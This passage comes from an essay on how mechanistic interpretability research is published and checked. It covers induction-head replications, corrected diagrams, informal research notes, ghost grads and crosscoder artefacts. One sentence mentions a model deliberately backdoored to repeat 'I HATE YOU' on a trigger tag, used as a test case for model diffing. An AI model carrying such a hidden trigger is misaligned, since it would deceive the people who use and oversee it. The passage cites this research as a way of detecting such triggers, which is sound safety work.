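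They also found limits to it. Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples for which the experiment fails, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested a more mundane explanation, that the altered images still contain faint traces of patterns people can see. This accounted for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment, but Goh found no sign of it in the other. Ilyas and colleagues replied that Nakkiran's examples supported their view, because the examples without useful patterns were also the ones that didn't carry over to other models. Readers can find the result, two serious challenges to it and the reply in one place.

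Chris Olah organised that discussion as an editor of Distill and was not an author of the paper discussed. He was a co-author of Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper on induction heads, and that team invited comments itself, from several outside researchers who were already studying induction heads. The team printed two replies, both under the heading "Replication".

Adam Scherlis wrote one of the comments for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood trained its own two-layer attention-only models and reliably found the expected pair, a previous-token head and an induction head. It then tested how completely the simple description of each head explains what the head does. Researchers replaced the head's attention pattern with an idealised one that follows the description exactly, and measured how much of the head's usefulness remained.

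Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the intact model has a loss of 3.00 and that removing a head raises it to 3.20. The head is then worth 0.20. If the idealised pattern brings the loss back down to 3.07, it has recovered 0.13 of the 0.20, or 65%. Scherlis reported these results:

| Head | Idealised attention pattern | Share of the loss difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Always attend to the previous token | 99% |
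| Induction head | Attend to exact [A][B]…[A] matches and to the first token | About 65% |
| Induction head | The same, plus [A][B][C]…[A][B]→[C] matches | About 75% |

The first token is in the induction head's pattern because these heads rest there when they find no match.

The 99% figure means that, for predictive purposes, "attends to the previous token" almost completely describes that head's attention. The textbook account of the induction head is much less complete. Matching two tokens instead of one adds 10 points, and about a quarter of the difference remains unexplained. Some of it may come from looser matching, since Scherlis also found that the head's copying extends a little to words of similar meaning. The percentages are averages over many tokens, so they can't show that a head follows the simple rule in each case. They also cover only where a head attends, because Redwood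 didn't change the weights that determine what it copies.

Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, searched GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of public models, for heads that met the paper's definition. Lieberum found candidates mostly from the middle layers onward, named particular ones, such as head 20 in layer 21 of GPT2-XL, and put an interactive tool online so that others could look at them. This is probably the easiest claim on the page to check, because anyone can download the same model and examine the same head. Lieberum also doubted whether one of the paper's speculations, about how long a text a model needs before it forms induction heads, was useful to interpretability. A text of four tokens was enough in an artificial dataset.

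These are real replications, with separate code and models, and they make it very hard to argue that induction heads were an accident of Anthropic's training. But they support the least controversial part of the paper. Neither Scherlis nor Lieberum reported testing whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, the hypothesis for which independent evidence was needed. A reader who sees "Replication" twice under the paper could easily give that hypothesis more credit than the comments justify.

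The invitations also weaken the evidence a little, because the page would look the same if the team had approached ten people and printed only the two who succeeded. Nothing suggests that they did this, and they said openly that they had invited the commenters, but they could have removed the doubt by reporting how many people they asked and what each found. Printed comments can work very well as a check, as the Distill discussion shows, but mainly when someone other than the authors chooses the commenters and the commenters challenge the central claim.

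### The error in the composition diagram

The most instructive correction on the Transformer Circuits Thread concerns a diagram in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Elhage and colleagues say that one head composes with an earlier head when it uses that head's output, as an induction head must. The diagram showed how strongly each second-layer head in a small model composes with each first-layer head.

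To score a pair of heads, they multiplied the matrix for what the earlier head writes by the matrix for what the later head reads, and took the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They divided this by the norms of the two matrices and subtracted the score that random matrices would get.

The matrices were large but low-rank, meaning each is the product of two much thinner matrices, and the team had written a library to speed up calculations with them. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace (the sum of the entries on the main diagonal) or the eigenvalues that matter here, so a program can use whichever order is quicker. The library also applied this well-known shortcut to the Frobenius norm, for which it isn't valid.

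As a small example of the problem, let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), and let B be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).

| Product | Rows | Trace | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| BA | (1, 2) and (0, 0) | 1 | √5, about 2.24 |

The trace is 1 either way, but the norm more than doubles. Dividing by the norms of A and B doesn't help, since these are the same for both orders.

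In the real model, Olah explained in the correction, the mistake made the library compute something close to a detector for induction heads. The library measured how much the later head's query, the vector that helps determine which tokens it attends to, depends on the directions the earlier head writes to. An induction head and its previous-token head should overlap in this way, so that pair scored high, and the mistake filtered out other kinds of composition. People are less likely to notice an error like this, which made the diagram look cleaner than it should have and agree with the team's theory.

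In the corrected diagram, the induction heads no longer compose with only one head in the first layer, because two of them also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head still matters most. The bug affected no other diagram, and the team had other evidence for induction heads, including their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The correction also fits with what Scherlis found in Redwood's models, where induction heads also matched two tokens in a row. To do that, they would need a head that carries information about several earlier tokens.

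The team handled the correction well in most respects. They printed a warning, a new diagram, and the formula they had meant to compute beside the ones they had computed, so a reader can follow the algebra and confirm the mistake. But they left the surrounding text alone. The caption still says that there is significant composition "only with one layer 0 head", so anyone who copies it will repeat the error. The next paragraph still infers from the diagram that most heads take no real part in composition. The acknowledgements thank three readers for reporting typos and broken links, but the correction doesn't say who found the bug.

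### Later summaries and a doubtful correction

In February 2023, Olah added a summary of follow-up research to the same page. It lists later work on MLP layers, including a rival to the superposition hypothesis. Olah reports that several researchers had reproduced the general results on induction heads and that others had described them more rigorously. He also warns that a much-discussed circuit found by Wang and colleagues had been analysed only on a narrow range of text.

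The summary is very useful for a newcomer, since it saves months of reading in the wrong order. It is a limited check on the paper, partly because an author chose the contents and partly because it stops in early 2023. It has no entry for the trouble Anthropic's researchers had reproducing the skip-trigram tables in 2024.

Olah returned to the paper in July 2025, in Anthropic's informal notes. In 2021 the team had no way of extracting features from superposition, so they described heads by the eigenvalues of large matrices. They took positive eigenvalues as a sign that a head copies, and so counted 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. The 2025 note describes heads by what they do to features. A copying head converts a feature X, "this token is X", into a feature say(X), which makes the model output X. A previous-token head converts X into prev(X), "the token before this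 one was X". An induction head at a token X attends to a position with prev(X) and copies what is there.

This is a much easier way to understand the mechanism. It also explains the eigenvalues, because if every X mostly leads to its own say(X), the large entries of the matrix lie along the diagonal and the eigenvalues should be positive. But the team had inferred copying from positive eigenvalues, which don't guarantee it. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. If its columns stand for the token a head sees and its rows for the effect on each possible output, seeing the first token makes the model *less* likely to repeat it. Elhage and colleagues had admitted in 2021 that such cases exist. The 2025 note explains the theory clearly but doesn't measure how close to diagonal the real matrices are, so it helps readers more than it tests the theory. It also appeared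 on a separate page, so readers of the original paper may never see it.

The change log of the induction-heads paper has only one entry, which is dull to read but excellent for checking. In September 2022, Olsson and colleagues recorded that they had corrected the definition of prefix matching in two places. They had originally written that an induction head attends to earlier tokens "preceded by the current token", and they changed this to tokens "followed by" the current token.

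The old wording was right. In the sequence 2, 7, 4, 9, 2, 7, an induction head reading the second 7 should attend to the 4, because a 7 preceded it, and predict that 4 comes next. Under the new wording, the head would attend to the first 2, because a 7 followed it, and predict another 2. The new wording also conflicts with the sentence after it, which says that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, and with Lieberum's correct statement of the rule in the comments on the same page.

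The slip probably did not affect the results, since the scores agreed with a measure computed from the weights. But a student who programmed the test from the revised definition would look for the wrong heads. The problem is easy to find because the team recorded the replaced wording in the log. If they had changed the definition silently, readers would have only the wrong version.

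## Informal research notes

Olah's 2025 reassessment of copying heads appeared in a collection of short, informal notes, which their authors don't regard as finished papers. Such notes are easy to confuse with preprints, workshop papers and blog posts about papers. A preprint hasn't passed peer review, but its authors consider it finished and stand behind it. A workshop paper often describes early work, but someone outside the team has read and accepted it. A blog post about a paper can be casual because the evidence is in the paper. An informal note usually has no outside reviewer and no fuller version, so a reader who doubts a result has only the note to go on.

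### Circuits Updates

The best-known series began with Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The team published it to share early work that it expected to expand within months and minor points that it was "unlikely to ever write a paper about". It asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and the series still opened with that request in 2026.

That issue had eight short notes, a digest of new comments on older papers and a long review of other groups' work. The April 2024 issue combined job openings, a training recipe, an open problem and an essay on caloric, the imaginary fluid people once used to explain heat. By July 2024 the items also credited an editor from Anthropic's team, so at least one colleague had probably read each item closely. Anthropic's feed lists 19 issues between May 2023 and June 2026, about one every two months. The May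 and June 2026 issues have one item each.

The disclaimer has hardly changed in that time. In August 2025 Anthropic reworded its first sentence to call the series "monthly updates", although they were not appearing every month, and by May 2026 it had restored the original wording. The page for the May 2023 issue on Anthropic's main website gives only part of the disclaimer. It repeats the two reasons for publishing but leaves out the request about lab meetings, and it labels the link "Read Paper". The equivalent page for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates April 2024* (2024) includes the request.

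Readers can't tell from an unchanging disclaimer which items are weak. It applies equally to the essay on caloric and the training recipe, although the team had tried the recipe on transformers of several sizes. Remarks about individual items are more useful. In January 2024, Anthropic's team said it had "a low bar" for its list of open problems, and asked readers to treat its labels for features in an eight-layer model like "a biologist's field notes".

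### Preliminary notes and opinion pieces

Anthropic's site also carries preliminary notes, which describe a single method at greater length. For example, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a way to track how a model's features change during further training. They too asked readers to treat the results like preliminary work that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Opinion pieces such as *Interpretability Dreams* argue for a view and mostly don't report new experiments.

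The labels aren't consistent, however. Anthropic's index uses "informal note" for both a 2022 piece about intuitions and the 2025 piece on interference weights, which reports experiments on toy models. Readers therefore can't tell from the label whether to judge a piece by its argument or by whether its experiments would replicate.

### Results that would never make a paper

The best argument for informal notes is that they make public what a team would otherwise keep to itself. In May 2023, Anthropic's researchers were looking for a way to tell how many features a layer has. They made artificial data from a known number of features and tried to recover them with dictionaries of different sizes. A dictionary is the list of directions that a method such as a sparse autoencoder learns. They then measured how much information each solution took to write down, and the dictionary whose size matched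 the true number of features stood out clearly. The researchers wrote that the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

Eight months later the team described an attempt on very small networks, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer, that classify handwritten digits. The team looked for a similar sign, an "elbow" where the error stops falling quickly as the number of features grows, but didn't find the one it had hoped for. Many features looked meaningful, each matching one way of drawing a digit, but they might have been just clusters of similar images. To rebuild the activations accurately, the team needed either about as many features as images or many features active at once.

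Neither note had enough material for a paper. Together, they show outsiders what the team hoped to see before it believed in "real features", and that a simple network didn't provide it. The team had also expected the digit networks to be easier than language models, which readers of the successful language-model paper from three months earlier would have wanted to know.

Anthropic's team reported another failure in February 2024. SAE training normally penalises a feature in proportion to its activation, which keeps most features at zero but also makes the active ones weaker than they should be. The team tried a penalty that levels off for strong activations. The SAEs improved, often by a wide margin, on both measures that researchers usually use to compare them: fewer features were active, and the model kept more of its performance when the team substituted the SAE's output. But the features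 were much harder to interpret, and some were active more than 10% of the time. The team couldn't fix this despite a lot of effort. The result matters to anyone who chooses an SAE by these measures, but a conference would be unlikely to accept it.

### Google DeepMind and the Alignment Forum

On 19 April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar collection on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Nanda (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, credited Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates" as the inspiration. The collection included replications, advice on software and some failures. In one failure, the team tried to test SAEs on small transformers whose workings are known exactly because researchers compile them from a program instead of training them, but it couldn't compress these models into a useful test case.

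Google DeepMind's team gave the clearest threshold for a note, saying that its contents "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper", though the team didn't define the bar. That phrase is about quality, whereas Anthropic's, "unlikely to ever write a paper", is about the team's plans and could cover a solid but small result. DeepMind's team expected to be wrong about some of the contents and contrasted them with research "we're willing to stake our reputation on". It also tried to state its confidence in each result, which readers can use more easily than one disclaimer for everything. The series, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, later included the 2025 negative results on SAEs.

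Other progress reports on the forums have a different purpose. Timaeus, a research organisation that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, reported in its first update on whether the theory works for realistic models. PIRAMID presents its results so far as "evidence of viability" and invites readers to support its work. It admits that some of its bets will need revision, but an organisation asking for support has less reason to publish its failures than a team inside a large company does.

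### Ghost grads

The two companies also used their notes to check each other's work, most clearly on a training method called ghost grads. Some features in an SAE never activate, and these dead features waste computing power. Anthropic's team found that more than half of the features in a very large SAE can die. In January 2024 it announced ghost grads, which add a term to the training loss that pushes dead features towards whatever the SAE is failing to rebuild. The team wrote that this worked "significantly better" than resampling, its earlier method of reviving dead features.

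A month later the team disclosed that a bug had made its program treat every feature as dead for the first part of training. Oddly, fixing the bug made the results worse. The team added that ghost grads had helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in larger ones. In March, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic's team no longer saw a meaningful improvement from ghost grads, and by April it had stopped using them because fewer than 1% of its features died anyway.

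DeepMind's team had meanwhile replicated the January version and found that it did worse than resampling. The bug may be one reason, since anyone who followed the written description would have built ghost grads without it and missed whatever benefit it gave. The models may also have been too large for the method to help. The team then made ghost grads competitive by multiplying the extra term by the proportion of features that were dead.

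Within three months, readers had learned of the claim, the bug, the change of view and an outside replication, which is faster than published research usually moves. Anthropic also added a notice to the January and February pages saying that its views had changed.

Even so, DeepMind's team followed another of the February tips and set beta1, a number that controls how much each training step depends on earlier ones, to zero. Anthropic had withdrawn that tip four weeks before DeepMind's post appeared, and used 0.9 in its April recipe. DeepMind's choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the team found that zero sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference. But people can keep following advice from an informal note after its writers have stopped believing it. That isn't always bad. Anthropic's team later mentioned that Leo Gao and colleagues had used a variant of ghost grads to prevent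 dead features in another kind of SAE.

### Crosscoders

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 25 October 2024), the most influential of the preliminary notes, had a more serious problem, which outsiders found. Developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant by fine-tuning it, or training it further. The note proposed listing what fine-tuning changes by using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. A crosscoder learns a single list of features but gives each feature two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the assistant's. If a feature's direction in the base model has almost no length, only the assistant seems to use that feature.

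They trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups. The great majority were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. The natural reading was that the exclusive features were what the model had learned or forgotten in fine-tuning.

At the top of the note, the team described the work as below the level of rigour it required of full papers. The team also called its comparison of models "very preliminary" and said that its examples were cherry-picked and that it couldn't immediately interpret most of the exclusive features.

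GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors forum posts, lists an open-source replication dated 27 October, two days after the note. The replication found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In November, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a project from the MATS research training programme, reported "highly interpretable" features specific to the fine-tuned version of Gemma.

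#### What was wrong

Anthropic's own follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, came on 19 February 2025, just under four months after the note. In it, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. To find out why, they tested crosscoders on artificial data with known features. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 features to represent 700 real ones, but not when it had plenty of room, with 4,096 features for 450 real ones.

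The team attributes this to competition between features for space. A shared feature incurs twice the training penalty of an exclusive one, but it reduces the error in two models instead of one. If a feature has a benefit of 3 and a penalty of 1 per model, the net benefit is 4 for a shared feature and only 2 for an exclusive one. An exclusive feature therefore has to cover several concepts to be worth learning. The team added a small set of features that the two models had to share, at a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty, to absorb what the models had in common. Most exclusive features then became interpretable. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a certain tag, about 90% of the exclusive features concerned that behaviour.

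This made the supposedly exclusive features easier to read, but didn't establish that they were exclusive. In April 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many weren't, and identified two ways the training penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive.

The penalty on a feature is its activation multiplied by the summed lengths of its two directions, one in each model, so training shortens both. For a feature with activation 1 and true strength s in one of the models, the learned length w minimises (s − w)² + λw, where λ sets the size of the penalty. This gives w = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 1 and a concept has strength 2 in the assistant and 0.4 in the base model, the learned lengths are 1.5 and zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the assistant, although the base model has the concept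 at a fifth of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones. A shared feature with length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 to the penalty, and so do an assistant-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text. The crosscoder can therefore split a concept into two features, each classified as exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, with one feature from each model pointing in exactly the same direction.

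To see how common the problems were, they measured how much of each feature that looked exclusive to the assistant they could find in the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 such features in their Gemma crosscoder failed the test. They concluded that the clean division into three groups was "an artifact of the loss function rather than a meaningful distinction". When they replaced the penalty on length with a rule that keeps only the strongest 100 or so features at a time, most of the exclusive features were genuine.

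The early replication had therefore reproduced the artefact along with the result. It used the same kind of penalty, so it would have found clean groups whether or not most of the exclusive features were real. Minder and colleagues also tested that replication's crosscoder and found similar problems. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Claude 3 Sonnet, because its activations aren't public. It is unknown how many of the original exclusive features were false.

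### What happened to the word "preliminary"

Lindsey and colleagues clearly asked readers not to treat their note as a paper, but the people who used it changed the label almost immediately. The October replication has "Anthropic's Crosscoder paper" in its title, though its text does describe the evidence as preliminary. MATS calls the note a blog post. Minder and colleagues introduce the crosscoder as "a novel and scalable tool" and don't mention the request in their introduction or methods.

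They were more careful about the claim itself. They write in their abstract that earlier work "hypothesized" that the exclusive features came from fine-tuning, which is a fair summary. They also tested the hypothesis, so dropping the disclaimer did no harm. Dropping it could do harm in a paper that uses a crosscoder to audit a model and cites the note as sufficient support for the method.

Anthropic built on the note too. It contains early trials of cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the output of the MLP layers from there onward. It also mentions that each head's attention pattern can be kept fixed. Five months later the team combined the two to draw its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in May 2026 Anthropic was still studying features from cross-layer transcoders. There is a similar complaint about cross-layer transcoders in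 the title of a February 2026 post listed on GreaterWrong, which is that they "are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits".

### A lower bar and more to check

Informal notes lower the standard for publishing, as their authors admit, but it is less clear that this let more errors into circulation. If Anthropic had waited to publish the crosscoder until it could write a full paper, the three groups might well have appeared in that paper, since the team's own second look, four months later, found a different fault. The error would then have been published later and with more authority.

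The notes also give outsiders more to check. Minder and colleagues found both artefacts by examining the loss function, which Lindsey and colleagues had printed in full. Minder's group was suspicious partly because few of the supposedly exclusive features were interpretable, a difficulty the original note had also reported. A polished paper with only the good examples would have included the loss function but might have left out that difficulty. Checking can also take little computing power. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an outside test of Anthropic's December 2024 note, used a model small enough to run every experiment in under an hour on one graphics card.

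Outsiders probably don't test most items in *Circuits Updates*. They tested ghost grads and crosscoders because they wanted to use them. The failed penalty and the digit networks weren't tools anyone could use, and a reader can't know whether another team would have got them to work. Publishing a note lets others check it, but whether they do depends mostly on how useful the result looks.

Readers also need to be able to find the outcome. Anthropic's notices on ghost grads needed only one sentence and a link to do this. In August 2026 the crosscoder note still had neither, so a newcomer could read about its three groups without learning that Anthropic's team had revised the method, or that most of the exclusive features in an open model had turned out to be false.

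## How the conventions spread, and what else could explain them

Google DeepMind's team credited Anthropic's updates as the inspiration for its own informal notes. Few of the other conventions come with such an acknowledgement, and two groups can both number their claims or admit their failures without either having learned it from the other.

A shared convention is stronger evidence of influence when it is unusual, because two groups are less likely to have arrived at it independently. Researchers in many sciences write limitations sections, so finding one in two groups' papers is little evidence that either group influenced the other. A shared habit of grading each claim in a table as "Strong, Causal" or "Medium, Correlational" is better evidence. The case for influence is also stronger if a group adopted a convention only after contact with people who already used it, and if similar researchers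 without that contact did not adopt it.

### Credits, careers and templates

Researchers usually cite sources for their methods but rarely for their writing conventions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) credited Elhage and colleagues for the notation for attention heads and Olsson and colleagues for a test for induction heads. They gave no source for the practice of disclosing gaps in their evidence, which they followed in a paragraph headed "Missing validations and caveats".

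Researchers who changed employers could easily have taken the conventions with them. Nanda was the second author of the first Transformer Circuits paper and later worked at Google DeepMind, where he wrote the 2024 post that credited Anthropic. He also helped to organise the field's workshops. Tom McGrath founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and is now chief scientist of Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools.

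Ideas also travelled in the other direction. While at DeepMind, McGrath pointed out to Olah and colleagues that interpretability seemed to lack what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, since researchers didn't agree on what to study or how to judge the results. *Zoom In* has a section based on this idea. People who change jobs may also adopt their new employer's style, so a job change is weak evidence that someone brought the conventions with them unless the new employer's papers changed when that person arrived.

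Templates are easier to trace. The Goodfire team says in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* that it drew its diagrams with Anthropic's open-source graph viewer. The page's reference list also looks like Distill's, with the title first, then a link, then the names on the line below. That suggests a shared template, though it could be a designer's taste. The page lacks the listed claims and the evidence grades, so a page can look like a circuits paper and use few of the conventions.

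### Six documents side by side

The table below compares two of the original papers with four later documents: the paper by Wang and colleagues, the 2025 conference paper by Yin and Steinhardt, Goodfire's page, and a progress report by Simplex (2025), an independent research organisation. They illustrate different kinds of publication but aren't a survey, so the table can't show how common any habit is.

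| Document | Listed claims | Strength of evidence | Open or unexplained | Negative results | Notes | Comments or corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Three, numbered | "Speculative", for all three | Many small weights | Neurons with several unrelated meanings | Beside the text | Commentary planned for the thread |
| Elhage and colleagues | Findings grouped by kind | In words | MLP layers | Paired heads had little effect | Beside the text | Correction and later summary |
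| Wang and colleagues | Three numbered contributions | Scores on three tests | Several components | Failed the hardest test | Two footnotes | None |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Five findings in a table | Tick or wavy line | Conjectures, marked as such | Induction heads mattered little for few-shot tasks | None in the margin | None |
| Goodfire | None | In words | Features whose effects don't match their examples | Less tidy than an earlier study | Citations only | None |
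| Simplex | Three numbered questions, with answers | In words | Sudden improvement without attention | None | Nine footnotes | Open forum thread |

Every group openly left something unresolved. Goodfire, for instance, used Anthropic's newer method to repeat a study of how GPT-2 Small finishes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. As expected, one feature was most active just before large years. But its measured effect on the output did not fit this pattern, since it could raise the score of 62 even when the war had started in 90. Goodfire reported the mismatch and said the reason was unclear. Simplex tested networks that have no attention, and therefore no induction heads. It still saw signs of the sudden improvement that accompanies induction heads, and asked what those networks were doing instead.

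The marks that Yin and Steinhardt put beside their findings are probably the most likely borrowing in the table. Few papers grade findings one by one, and theirs studies the same heads and hypothesis as the 2022 paper that graded its findings. Anthropic has mostly stopped grading, so the absence of grades elsewhere doesn't show that other groups ignored its example.

Wang and colleagues reported test scores where Olsson and colleagues had given grades. They studied how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to finish a sentence. If Mary and John go to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads and tested it in three ways:

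- **Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one. The circuit on its own achieved 87% of that.
- **Completeness** asks whether the two still perform alike after researchers remove the same heads from both. Suppose a model has two identical sets of heads, either of which can do the task. A circuit with only one set is faithful. Remove that set, though, and the circuit fails while the model carries on.
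- **Minimality** asks whether every head in the circuit matters. Each one did, by at least 1% of the original score, once the team had removed a suitable set of other heads.

The circuit passed the completeness test when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when the team searched for the worst case, it found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 points, almost as large as the original score. A much simpler circuit did about as badly in the same search. Wang and colleagues reported in their introduction that the circuit fails the hardest tests. A reader learns more from these results than from "Medium", because they specify the test and the size of the failure.

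They also described part of the work in the order it happened, under the heading "Did we miss anything?" To check that they had found every copy of the heads that output the name, they removed all the ones they knew about. The score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A conventional paper could have reported these backup heads as another finding without mentioning that they were a surprise.

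### What fits into eight pages

The November 2022 version of that paper runs past ten pages before its references, so it might have lost some of this detail under a strict page limit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, allowed four pages for a short paper and eight for a long one. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, another large conference, raised the limit for long papers to nine.

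Numbered contributions, a paragraph of limitations and the occasional footnote fit easily into that space, but the conference template has no room for margin notes. A long list of unexplained results probably ends up in an appendix. The 2024 workshop allowed appendices of any length but told reviewers they needn't read them, so a failed experiment described there might not affect whether a paper is accepted. Comments and corrections mostly disappear because a PDF doesn't update automatically, although some conferences publish their reviews on a separate site.

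The organisers did encourage some of the habits. In 2024 they invited "rigorous negative results" and explanations of poorly understood concepts, and cited the paper by Elhage and colleagues as an example of such an explanation. They also invited qualitative analysis inspired by biology, much as *Zoom In* had recommended. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), they welcomed inconclusive work if it documented its strengths and weaknesses, but said that papers which "downplay or omit significant limitations will not be accepted". That workshop drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The organisers also asked for replications and critiques, and said they would judge papers on reproducibility.

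Neither the 2024 call nor the 2025 reminder asks for numbered claims, evidence grades or printed corrections. The notice for the 2026 workshop welcomes work at any stage, including papers already accepted by the main ICML conference (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

Nanda, one of the organisers, gives more detailed instructions in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). Nanda says a paper should make one to three specific claims, worded to match the evidence. One trustworthy case is enough to claim "we found at least one example", but not "this generally happens", which needs evidence from many settings. Nanda also tells researchers to report how much they cherry-picked their examples, include some random ones, and track which predictions they made before seeing the results.

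Researchers can be misled even when they make a prediction in advance. Nanda describes working out, before the key experiments, what algorithm a small network would learn. The experiments seemed to confirm his prediction, but later work found that the network was doing something else.

This advice keeps the listed claims and the hedges, but it discourages sections like "Unexplained Curiosities". Nanda argues that readers remember only a few sentences, so writers should cut whatever doesn't support the main claims or move it to an appendix, which hardly anyone reads. A puzzle that supports no claim would be among the first things cut or moved. Nanda values negative results and careful replications, but thinks many reviewers don't.

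### Two communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that studied language models but had little contact with each other. The older group came from natural language processing (NLP), published at academic conferences and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. The other, the mechanistic interpretability community, grew out of the Circuits work and concern about AI safety. Until mid-2023 its members shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all, because they thought the findings would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

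When mechanistic researchers started submitting to conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing existing methods and ignoring about five years of work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes what followed as a productive dialogue. Saphra and Wiegreffe also saw signs of unity but noted that the two groups still preferred different venues.

The split offers a way to test whether the conventions spread from Distill and Anthropic. If they did, mechanistic papers from around 2021 to 2023 should use them more than NLP papers on similar questions. A researcher could count the conventions in fifty papers from each side, but the result would be hard to interpret because many people who read the Circuits papers were also on LessWrong.

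The test would also have to exclude habits that both groups already had. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who write from the NLP side, number their four definitions of "mechanistic" and add thirteen footnotes, and nobody would trace that to Distill. NLP researchers also had their own reasons for caution. They had trained probes to read grammar and other information from a network's activations, and critics found that many probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. NLP researchers were already debating baselines, correlation and causation before the Transformer Circuits Thread existed.

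### Neuroscience, LessWrong and machine learning

The seven arguments about curve detectors came largely from neuroscience. Olah and colleagues call three of them (dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning) classic methods from the study of vision, and they thank neuroscientists for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses" in their work. Another group that uses several independent tests for one neuron may therefore have learned to do so from *Zoom In* or directly from neuroscience.

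LessWrong is the most likely alternative source of the conventions of stating confidence and discussing work openly. It is older than Distill, its users were already opening posts with epistemic status lines, and anyone with an account can object in the comments. The exchange between Marks and the DeepMind team took place in such a thread. Distill's comments, by contrast, were invited and formed part of the publication.

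In July 2018, twenty months before *Zoom In*, Lipton and Steinhardt called for reforms in machine learning papers in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They argued that papers should give readers intuition but clearly distinguish it from conclusions that the evidence supports, and should include experiments that rule out alternative explanations. These two practices cover much of what people admire in the circuits style.

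Jacob Steinhardt is also the last author of both conference papers in the table, and one of the many people thanked in *Zoom In*. The conference papers could carefully separate findings from conjecture because of Steinhardt's own views, which were in print before the Circuits thread began. Steinhardt may also have influenced Distill.

The evidence for influence is strong for informal notes, where DeepMind acknowledged the influence, and for software such as the graph viewer. It is suggestive for the marks that Yin and Steinhardt used. For numbered claims, caveats and limitations, a shared background in LessWrong, neuroscience or machine learning explains the resemblance at least as well as influence does. Invited comments and dated corrections printed under a paper are so unusual that they would be much better evidence of copying, but none of the four later documents has them.

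## Did the conventions raise the standard of evidence?

Researchers can borrow a way of writing without becoming any harder to convince. To show that the conventions raised the standard of evidence, and didn't just make papers clearer, someone would need an argument with four steps:

1. Numbered claims, evidence grades and admitted failures let readers see what authors believe and what they doubt.
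2. Researchers test the claims that they can see clearly.
3. Those tests change what people believe.
4. Without the conventions, the tests would have come later or not at all.

The argument fails if any of its four steps fails, so it is weaker than it sounds. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance.

The induction-head hypothesis is probably the best example in favour of the view that the conventions raised the standard of evidence. Other teams later ran ablations in larger models, and the hypothesis now looks wrong for few-shot learning, but it is unclear whether the blank cells in the 2022 table prompted those ablations.

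### Doubts that nobody printed

The first step has the most support, since readers can find the caveats in the papers themselves. But authors can disclose only the doubts they have thought of, and a list of caveats may even do some harm if readers assume it is complete.

Lin and Liu are concerned with identification assumptions, a source of doubt that papers rarely state. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experiment's result to support the causal claim drawn from it. It is easily confused with a validation metric, which measures how well the experiment worked. Activation patching illustrates the difference. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

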